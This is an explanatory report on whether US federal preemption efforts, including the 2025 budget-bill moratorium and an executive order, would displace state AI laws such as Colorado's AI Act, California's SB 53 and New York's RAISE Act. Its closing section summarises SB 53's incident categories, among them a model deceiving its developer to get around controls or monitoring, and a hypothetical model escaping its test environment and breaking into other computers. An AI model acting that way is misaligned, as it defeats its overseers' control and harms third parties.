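# Federal preemption of state AI laws and whether it reaches frontier-model statutes

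## How federal law displaces state law, and the two kinds of state AI law at stake

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate artificial intelligence, but the states have written most of the rules so far. In 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, every state introduced AI legislation and 38 adopted some. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from enforcing such laws through a proposed ten-year ban on enforcement, an executive order and several bills. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law *preemption*.

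Supporters of federal preemption have mainly cited state rules against algorithmic discrimination, especially Colorado's, and the cost of complying with a "patchwork" of state regimes. A few states also have laws addressing the danger that the most powerful AI models might cause a catastrophe. Whether a preemption measure would also displace those laws depends on its exact wording and legal form.

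### Express and implied preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Preemption follows from that clause and shapes the rules for medicines, banks, airlines, cars and tobacco. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a survey for the research service of Congress, divides preemption into express preemption, which a federal statute or regulation states explicitly, and implied preemption, which courts infer.

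*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) is an example of express preemption. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California imposed further requirements, and the Supreme Court held that the federal act preempted them, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules.

Courts infer *conflict preemption* when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The Supreme Court illustrated the first case with a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8%, which together would make it illegal to sell any avocado in that state.

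*Field preemption* goes further, applying where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room to regulate. The registration of foreign nationals is such a field. Arizona made it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, and in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) the Court held that federal law preempted the provision, even though Arizona had only repeated a federal duty. The Court is reluctant to find such fields, and a long and intricate federal scheme is not enough by itself.

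In every category, the outcome depends on the purpose of Congress, which courts look for first in the text. Small differences in wording can therefore determine whether a state law survives. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject reaches further than one that displaces them only where a federal rule is "covering" the subject. The federal railway safety statute uses "covering". In a state-law suit over an accident at a level crossing, the Court held that federal speed limits covered train speed and so barred the claim that the train had gone too fast. It allowed the claim about inadequate warning devices because the federal rules on crossings did not cover that subject closely enough.

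Many statutes also contain a *savings clause*, a list of the state laws that the preemption clause leaves alone. Courts give these clauses weight, but they don't guarantee that a state law will survive. The Supreme Court has held that implied preemption can still defeat a state claim that an express clause doesn't reach. States also can't count on the "presumption against preemption", the principle that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues report that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped using it when a statute expressly preempts state law.

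### Floors and ceilings

A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a *ceiling* forbids them to go further than federal law. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report a serious incident to a federal agency within 15 days. A state could require a report to its own officials within 72 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

If the federal rule is a floor, the state rule still applies. A company operating in that state has 72 hours to report to the state and 15 days to report to the federal agency. In a state without its own rule, only the federal deadline applies. If a state set a longer deadline, such as 30 days, companies would still have to meet the federal one.

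If the federal rule is a ceiling, the state can no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline, and the company has 15 days everywhere. The state might still be able to keep its own 15-day rule. The Supreme Court has read two statutes that preempt state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones as allowing states to impose matching requirements and attach their own remedies.

Preemption is hard to determine when a federal statute sets a 15-day reporting deadline, a state sets a 72-hour one, and the federal statute does not specify whether it displaces state law. A company can comply with both by reporting everything within 72 hours. To escape the state deadline, it would have to persuade a court that Congress intended the 15-day deadline to strike a balance that states may not alter.

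Two car safety cases, which Adkins and colleagues compare, suggest how such an argument might fare. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulations let carmakers choose among several devices for protecting occupants, because the Department of Transportation wanted airbags to spread gradually. The Court held that the regulations preempted a state-law claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because the choice was itself a federal objective. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules let carmakers choose between two types of seatbelt, but the Court let a state-law claim proceed because the department had offered the choice for minor reasons of design and cost. The fate of the 72-hour rule would likewise depend on why Congress had picked 15 days, which is an uncomfortable question to leave to litigation. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called on the Court to abandon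 this branch of the doctrine, but a majority has not yet agreed.

Congress could also forbid the state rule without replacing it. A *moratorium*, a ban on enforcing state laws for a fixed period, can work this way. The company in the example would then owe neither a state nor a federal report. Someone who favours a single national reporting rule could reasonably oppose that, so it matters whether a proposal for "uniformity" includes a federal standard.

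### Why an executive order cannot preempt by itself

Only Congress, or a federal agency using power Congress has given it, can preempt state law. An executive order is an instruction from the President to executive branch officials, and is neither a statute nor a regulation issued under one.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) wrote that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Ropes & Gray reached the same conclusion.

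The President can tell agencies to use their existing powers, but those powers are limited. For example, the order has the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Congress gave the FCC authority over telecommunications services such as mobile telephony. AI services typically fall outside that category, according to *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn. The FCC cannot preempt state law on services it has no authority to regulate.

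The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is in a somewhat better position because it can issue certain regulations that preempt conflicting state law. But the order calls on it only for a policy statement, which does not have the force of law. The federal ban on deception also would probably not displace a state AI law unless that law required a company to do something unfair or deceptive, according to Sehgal's (2026) presentation to Vermont legislators, *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

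Companies have to obey a state law until a court rules against it, even if they have a sound claim that federal law preempts it. A company can raise preemption as a defence when the state tries to enforce the law or, in some circumstances, sue beforehand. The federal government can also sue the state directly. An order can still influence states without a court ruling. Bullock thought this order's threat to withhold federal grants was the part most likely to affect state legislation, because states that depend on the money might drop their AI bills.

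### Laws on present harms: the Colorado AI Act

A *harm-based* AI law deals with injuries that AI systems can already cause in ordinary use, such as discrimination in hiring, lending or housing. Supporters of preemption most often cite the example of the Colorado AI Act (*Senate Bill 24-205*), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024.

The act focuses on "high-risk" systems, which it defines by what they do, regardless of their size or power. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affects a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. For example, a score that a loan officer consults is a substantial factor if it helps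 the officer decide and could change the result. Spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers are exempt unless they play such a role in a consequential decision.

The act requires companies to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people on grounds such as age, race, sex, disability or religion. According to the December 2025 order, the act forces AI models to produce false results. Bullock, who thinks the act is a bad law, replies that because the definition covers only unlawful discrimination, the act could require an untruthful output only if some other valid law already did.

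The act divides duties between *developers*, who build or substantially modify a system, and *deployers*, who use it. If a software firm sells a program for scoring rental applicants to a property company with 200 employees, the firm is the developer and the property company is the deployer. The firm must give the property company documentation on the kinds of data used to build the program, its known limitations, how the firm tested it for discrimination, and how to use and monitor it. The firm must also publish a summary of how it manages the risk of discrimination. If it learns that the program has probably caused discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the state attorney general and the deployers it knows of.

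The property company, as deployer, needs a risk-management programme and an *impact assessment*, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and of the steps taken against those risks. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Before it decides on applicants, it must tell them that it is using the program. If it turns an applicant down, it must give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

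Deployers with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from the risk programme and the impact assessment if they meet certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. They must still use reasonable care and give consumers the required notices.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A company that has carried out the listed duties is presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general can rebut that presumption. Individuals cannot sue under the act, though Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that many people feared private litigants would try to exploit the act's ambiguities anyway.

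These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. Polis had signed the act with reservations and had asked legislators to revisit it during 2025. They could not agree on changes in the regular session, and in a special session that August they only delayed the start to 30 June 2026, through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025). According to Bullock, Polis, a Democrat, even supported broad federal preemption to be rid of his own state's law. In May 2026, Colorado repealed and replaced the provisions before they took effect, so no company ever had to perform the main duties of the state law that featured most in the case for preemption. The new provisions, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises, impose duties from 1 January 2027.

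### Laws on frontier models

A *frontier-model* law applies to the companies that develop the most powerful AI models and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable risk of mass casualties, typically more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The main examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois has followed with SB 315. The property company in the example above has no duties under such a law, no matter how it chooses its tenants. Bullock describes SB 53 as, by most accounts, a light-touch transparency law that requires safety protocols like those every frontier developer already publishes.

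One can therefore think that Colorado's act is a mistake and SB 53 is sensible, as Bullock more or less does. Objections to annual impact assessments for landlords and employers don't obviously apply to a safety protocol at a handful of AI laboratories. The objection to a patchwork of state laws applies more easily to frontier-model laws, since a developer that sells its model nationwide may face several of them at once.

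A single federal clause can displace both kinds of state law, even though the arguments treat them separately. Colorado's act defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which covers the largest frontier models as well as tenant-screening programs. A federal clause that displaced all state laws regulating AI systems, with a definition as broad as Colorado's, would displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act along with the rules on hiring and housing, regardless of the examples its sponsors had used to argue for it. A clause confined to algorithmic discrimination would displace neither statute. The question for each attempt since May 2025 is therefore whether an effort justified by pointing to laws like Colorado's would also remove laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

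## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, May to July 2025

The first attempt to preempt state AI laws was a section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill central to President Trump's 2025 agenda. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The section would have stopped every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

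The committee spent more than 26 hours on its part of the bill. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, moved to delete the ban and lost 29 to 24, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a 2026 advocacy piece. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

### The House text

Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives passed also barred state and local governments, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any of their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The committee's first draft had covered laws "regulating" AI. The longer wording and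 an exemption for criminal laws were added shortly before the floor vote, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The ban applied only to enforcement, so states could still pass AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed this out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, though she doubted that many states would do so. The section had no cut-off date, so it covered future laws as well as existing ones. If Congress had enacted it with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, a state that passed an AI law in 2029 could not have enforced it until July 2035. The section contained no federal rules to replace the state laws.

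The definitions were very wide. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI legislation, gives them in full:

- An *AI model* is a software component that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from defined inputs.
- An *AI system* is "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly using AI.
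- An *automated decision system* is a computational process that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to materially influence or replace a human decision. The process can derive from ordinary statistical modelling or data analytics.

The tenant-scoring program used to illustrate Colorado's act fits the last definition, and a frontier model fits the first. None of the definitions sets a minimum size, cost or capability, so they don't distinguish a frontier model from a spam filter. The words "hardware" and "utility" also raised concerns about data centres. In May, the National Conference of State Legislatures warned the committee that the ban would undercut state control over their permitting and construction.

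A state law could escape the ban in two ways, one of which was to meet three conditions. First, its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as permits and zoning to help people adopt it. Second, it could not impose substantive rules on AI covering design, documentation, data handling, performance, liability, taxes or fees, or any "other requirement", unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Third, any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and non-AI systems.

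Because the drafters joined these conditions with "and", a general consumer-protection statute fails the test on a literal reading, since no legislature passed it to promote AI. Such a statute would probably have survived anyway, because it doesn't regulate AI models or systems and so never falls under the ban. But a company facing a consumer-protection suit over its chatbot could have argued that the ban applied.

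The other exemption let states enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. Cantwell noted that a state could therefore prosecute someone who spread AI-generated sexual images, but the victim could not use a state law that gave her a right to sue.

### Why the Senate turned to broadband money

Republicans were using *budget reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill on taxes and spending by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation bills must obey the *Byrd rule*, which bars provisions extraneous to the budget. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer decides on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, and overriding the decision takes 60 votes (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year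 moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025).

The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from budget reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or one that is "merely incidental" to their policy purpose. A ban on enforcing state laws, by itself, neither spends nor saves federal money, and the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, thought the House version was unlikely to survive the rule.

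Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The Commerce Department makes BEAD grants to 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). Cruz's text of 5 June added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and, as Roll Call (2025) reported, made a state's eligibility depend on pausing its AI regulation. This was the first time BEAD had been used to put pressure on states over their AI laws.

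It is doubtful that the first Senate draft worked as a funding condition. A separate analysis by the Center for American Progress argued that the ban in that draft would have bound even states that took no money, despite what the committee's summary implied. Later drafts tied the ban more closely to the funding. By 23 June the parliamentarian had approved a text that called the ban a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), and Cruz published another revision on 25 June. A one-page explanation from the Senate Commerce Committee described the pause as voluntary because a state that took none of the $500 million would not have to observe it.

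Opponents replied that much more than $500 million was at stake. Commerce had already committed $42.45 billion of BEAD money to the states, and the new funding was about 1.2% of that. The bill would have let the department "deobligate", or take back, grant funds from a state that broke the pause. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded that this power also applied to the earlier money, because the clause covered "grant funds" without limiting them by source or date. A state that accepted even a small part of the new money and then accidentally broke the pause could have lost its whole broadband grant.

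A state that declined the new money was safer, but Bullock and Arnold still saw a risk. Commerce could already take money back for reasons such as poor performance. If it then offered that money again, the pause might be a condition of accepting it.

Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that every state would have to certify compliance to receive its existing grant. She gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million of BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On her reading, Utah could not have passed that money on to broadband companies until it stopped enforcing the law, even if it wanted none of the new funding. The wording at the end of June doesn't support so broad a reading, since it required certification only from states that had received some of the new appropriation. States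 that took the new money would still have been at risk.

Calling the pause a grant condition raised another problem. The federal government normally withholds a grant if a state breaks a condition, but the pause was written as a prohibition under which no covered state "may enforce" the laws in question. Courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private companies to sue. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, expected AI companies to have the same right. They argued that this broke the Byrd rule, because a right for outsiders to sue could not be a necessary term of a grant between Commerce and a state. As far as they could tell, the parliamentarian had not ruled on the point.

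### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator Cruz most needed to win over. Her state's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, and she had long worked on children's safety online. In late June, according to Axios, she privately sent Cruz a proposal for a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil torts and children's online safety laws.

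On Sunday 29 June the two agreed on a different text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that received part of the new $500 million. The operative sentence otherwise kept the House wording. Most of the definitions did too, but "AI system" now expressly included software and applications.

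The exceptions changed more. The drafters replaced "and" with "or", so that a law could qualify either by promoting AI or by imposing no special requirements on it. They kept the limits on fees and dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. They also rewrote the exemption for generally applicable laws to list examples, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The list also included common law, the rules that courts develop case by case.

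A qualification after the list required the exempt laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and in a way that reasonably served their broader purposes. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a sequel to the earlier commentary, that this test would defeat the exemptions Blackburn had negotiated. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies would bear almost all of its burden, which makes that burden disproportionate nearly by definition. The qualification appears to govern the whole list rather than only the last item, common law, because a comma separates it from that item. Common law is also so general that it is the item least likely to single out AI.

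In an interview for Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025), Cruz had said that the earlier text "does not impact in any way" the ELVIS Act. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treated the new list as simply clarifying which general laws were safe. Arnold and Bullock have the stronger argument. If the drafters had wanted to protect the ELVIS Act however much it burdened AI companies, they could have exempted laws on voice and likeness outright.

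The text doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone, but critics often predicted that in litigation states would have to prove that their laws were not a disproportionate burden. That was a fair worry for a state attorney general, who would have had to argue over the phrase before reaching the merits of a case.

### Four frontier-model duties under the two texts

SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills in the summer of 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Neither the House text nor the compromise had a cut-off date, so either would have applied to both statutes as soon as they took effect.

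A frontier-model law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk), report serious incidents, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, and pay penalties for violations. Based on the moratorium's wording alone, these requirements would probably have fared as follows.

| Duty | House text: all states, ten years | Compromise: states that took the new money, five years |
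|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Unenforceable, as a "documentation" requirement on AI models | Unenforceable, on the same ground |
| Report incidents | Unenforceable, as a "documentation" or "other" requirement | Unenforceable, on the same ground |
| Protect whistleblowers | Open to argument; safest in a law covering all employers | Open to argument; safest in a law covering all employers |
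| Pay civil penalties | Unenforceable wherever the duty behind the penalty is | Unenforceable wherever the duty behind the penalty is |

A state's best defence of the first two duties would have been that they regulate companies rather than models, but this defence is weak because the duties fall on a company for having trained a certain kind of model and concern what that model might do. The exceptions also mention documentation requirements "on" AI models, so the drafters evidently thought that requiring paperwork about a model counted as regulating it. The exception for streamlined reporting procedures doesn't help either, since a frontier-model law creates a new report.

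The moratorium may have left a small gap for models that a developer uses only internally, before any release. A state could have argued that such a model had not yet "entered into interstate commerce". But courts read that phrase broadly, and a developer with offices and computers in several states could easily have rebutted that argument.

Whistleblower protection is the hardest case. A rule against dismissing an employee regulates employment, and a statute that protected workers in every industry would have been safe under either text. But the frontier-model version protects AI developers' staff who report catastrophic risks from models, so a company could call it an AI-specific requirement. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court tested a statute as a whole or each provision separately. The main ban referred to "any law or regulation". Cantwell assumed that courts would test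 each provision separately, at least with privacy laws, where she expected them to block only the parts about AI. Under that approach, the whistleblower section of a frontier-model law had a reasonable chance of surviving even if the rest did not.

The criminal exemption in the House text gave states an incentive to choose harsher penalties. The frontier bills relied on civil penalties, which the ban would have stopped, but a state that made it a crime to withhold a safety framework could have kept enforcing that duty. The compromise removed the exemption and, with it, this option.

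The compromise's new exemptions would not have protected SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A law written for a handful of AI developers isn't generally applicable, and catastrophic risk was not among the listed examples. The burden of such a law also falls entirely on AI companies, which is what put the ELVIS Act at risk. Common-law claims were on the list, so victims of a disaster caused by a model could still have tried to sue the developer for negligence, but the states would have lost the rules intended to prevent the disaster.

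For frontier-model laws, the biggest difference between the two texts was that the House ban bound every state, while the Senate compromise bound only those that accepted a share of $500 million in new money. California could have avoided the moratorium by refusing its share. Some conservatives disliked the Senate approach for this reason. An article in The Daily Signal argued that it would fail to rein in California while putting broadband money for conservative states and rural areas at risk. Refusing might not have been easy, because Commerce might have used its claw-back power over the $42.45 billion to press states into accepting. Cantwell warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have the power to deny funding to states that declined. Even so, a state willing to risk that funding could have kept its frontier-model law.

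Blackburn's private proposal would have been less favorable to the two frontier bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, than to most other state AI rules, because it exempted existing laws and neither bill had been enacted yet. But its two-year moratorium would have expired in the summer of 2027.

### The supporters' reasons

Supporters talked mostly about the number of state regimes. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told reporters, adding that AI "doesn't understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025). In the House committee, Republicans argued that 50 sets of state rules would make it too hard to develop federal ones (Government Technology, *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*). Cruz wrote in a paper that no single state should "set AI rules for the entire country" and warned of an "unworkable patchwork" of conflicting laws (quoted in MLex,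 *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill*, 2025).

*Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, presented the ban as a way to beat China in AI by giving developers and investors more certainty. Cruz also said a pause would help small technology firms.

He also made a political argument, telling CFO Dive that the compromise would deny the Left "a backdoor to push their woke social agenda through AI regulation". After the defeat he complained of groups that wanted "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He named no law in either quote, but the obvious target is rules against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's. The complaint does not seem to apply to a report on whether a model can help someone build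 a biological weapon.

At least one advocate of preemption had frontier safety bills in mind. After the vote, Digital Liberty called for a federal moratorium in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* and gave California's SB 1047 as an example of hasty state action. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill stricter than SB 53, in 2024. The group objected that the bill would have made developers liable for harmful uses of their AI.

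The opponents' papers describe more fully which laws the ban would have affected. Cantwell's summary lists Colorado's act, California's transparency rules for generative AI, bans on rent-setting software, and laws on deepfakes and on state agencies' own use of AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's later *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* adds old statutes on automated telephone calls and several pending chatbot bills. Neither list includes SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The ban plainly covered frontier-model laws, but both sides gave most of their attention to other things.

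Cruz also maintained that the pause would not affect "tech-neutral" state laws, such as general consumer-protection statutes. That description of the exemptions was roughly accurate, subject to the burden test. But the exemptions for tech-neutral laws would not have protected a frontier-model law, which applies to one technology by design.

### The coalition against the moratorium

State officials of both parties opposed the ban. According to Urwin (2025), in *What Trump’s ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Means for AI Regulation*, forty state attorneys general opposed it, and Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, who helped lead their letter to Congress, warned that AI "creates new risks we don't fully understand". Among state legislators, 260 Republicans, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter opposing it. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, according to a report collected in Ground News'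 *Sen. Marsha Blackburn Strips AI Moratorium From Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Budget*.

Many of these officials had their own laws to protect. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had just signed a broad AI law, which would probably have endangered his state's share of the new money. The pause would have applied to this law, although the chairman pushing for it was also from Texas.

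Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined Blackburn in defending states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill in May, announced in June that she opposed the AI moratorium and would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so her opposition could have defeated it.

Outside government, more than 70 advocacy groups wrote to congressional leaders in May, and a coalition of over 130 later rejected the compromise. Hendrix noted in Tech Policy Press that consumer groups, trade unions, civil rights groups and religious organisations took part. They mainly objected that Congress would abolish state protections, especially for children, without replacing them.

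The coalition also included people concerned with catastrophic risk, though its joint letters were about other harms. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and then SB 53, criticized the moratorium early on in a news story that MarketBeat republished. Encode, a youth-led group that had backed SB 1047, signed the May letter, which warned that companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control" and then discussed the effects on children. The warning about a lack of rules applies at least as strongly to frontier models, because in 2025 no federal statute required a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident.

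Some critics liked the pause and disliked the method. A scholar at the ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* said that ill-conceived state AI laws "deserve a pause" but that using broadband grants to get one set a bad precedent. (ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a research centre sympathetic to business.)

### The collapse of the deal and the 99 to 1 vote

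The compromise lasted about a day. Critics immediately attacked the burden test, and on Monday 30 June Blackburn's office confirmed to Axios that the deal was off. Blackburn said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law.

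Blackburn, with Cantwell, Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins, then proposed an amendment to delete the whole AI section. With 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, they needed four Republicans for a majority. Blackburn and Collins were two, and Hawley and Paul had already spoken against the ban, so the amendment had a real chance of passing even before other Republicans supported it.

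Cruz withdrew the compromise and supported the amendment. He acknowledged that many other senators did not want to hold a vote on the issue, The Hill reported, as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, during an overnight series of votes on the budget bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the section. The section still contained the ten-year moratorium, because the five-year version had been withdrawn with the compromise. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the section. He opposed the wider bill, so even his vote is hard to interpret as a judgement on AI.

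Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. After the deal failed and the sponsor gave up, Republicans who favoured a national rule had nothing to gain by voting to keep the section, and doing so risked trouble for the president's bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that deleting the section removed a major sticking point for some conservatives. Lindsey Graham had said days earlier that "we've got to have uniformity", but he voted with the majority to remove the section. Cruz still wanted a moratorium and blamed "outside interests" for its defeat.

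Blackburn and Cantwell, who both opposed the moratorium, had not rejected federal preemption in principle. Blackburn objected to removing state laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the result as a chance to work on a "new federal framework", but did not say whether states could exceed it. Blackburn later introduced her own preemption bill, abbreviated TRUMP AMERICA AI, whose full title includes the phrase "Regulatory Interstate Chaos" as something the bill would end.

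The vote shows that almost no senator would publicly defend a ten-year ban with no federal standard behind it, even with the president's support. It is much weaker evidence of their views on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because senators never voted on frontier-model laws separately. A senator who wanted to stop Colorado's act but leave California free to demand safety frameworks could not express that preference. Supporters of preemption soon began looking for another bill that Congress had to pass, and by the end of the year they had tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

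## California and New York pass frontier-model laws, and Illinois follows

New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the moratorium. California's legislature passed SB 53 that September, but it became law first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

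### California's SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a working group to develop a policy on frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The group's work led to SB 53. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. In July 2025 the committee added annual audits by outside firms, starting in 2030 to give the young audit industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

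The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model that starts below the threshold can exceed it with further training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a *frontier developer*. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large frontier developer* and has many more duties.

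SB 53 applies the catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to a single incident. The incident must result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

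A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The state doesn't set the capability thresholds or prescribe the response when a model crosses one. A developer can therefore comply by following a lax rule it wrote for itself, but breaking a rule it has published violates state law. It can loosen the rule later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

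Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

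Frontier developers have 15 days from discovery to report a *critical safety incident* to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
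- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three cases apply only if someone has already been harmed. A model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers may not qualify if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion.

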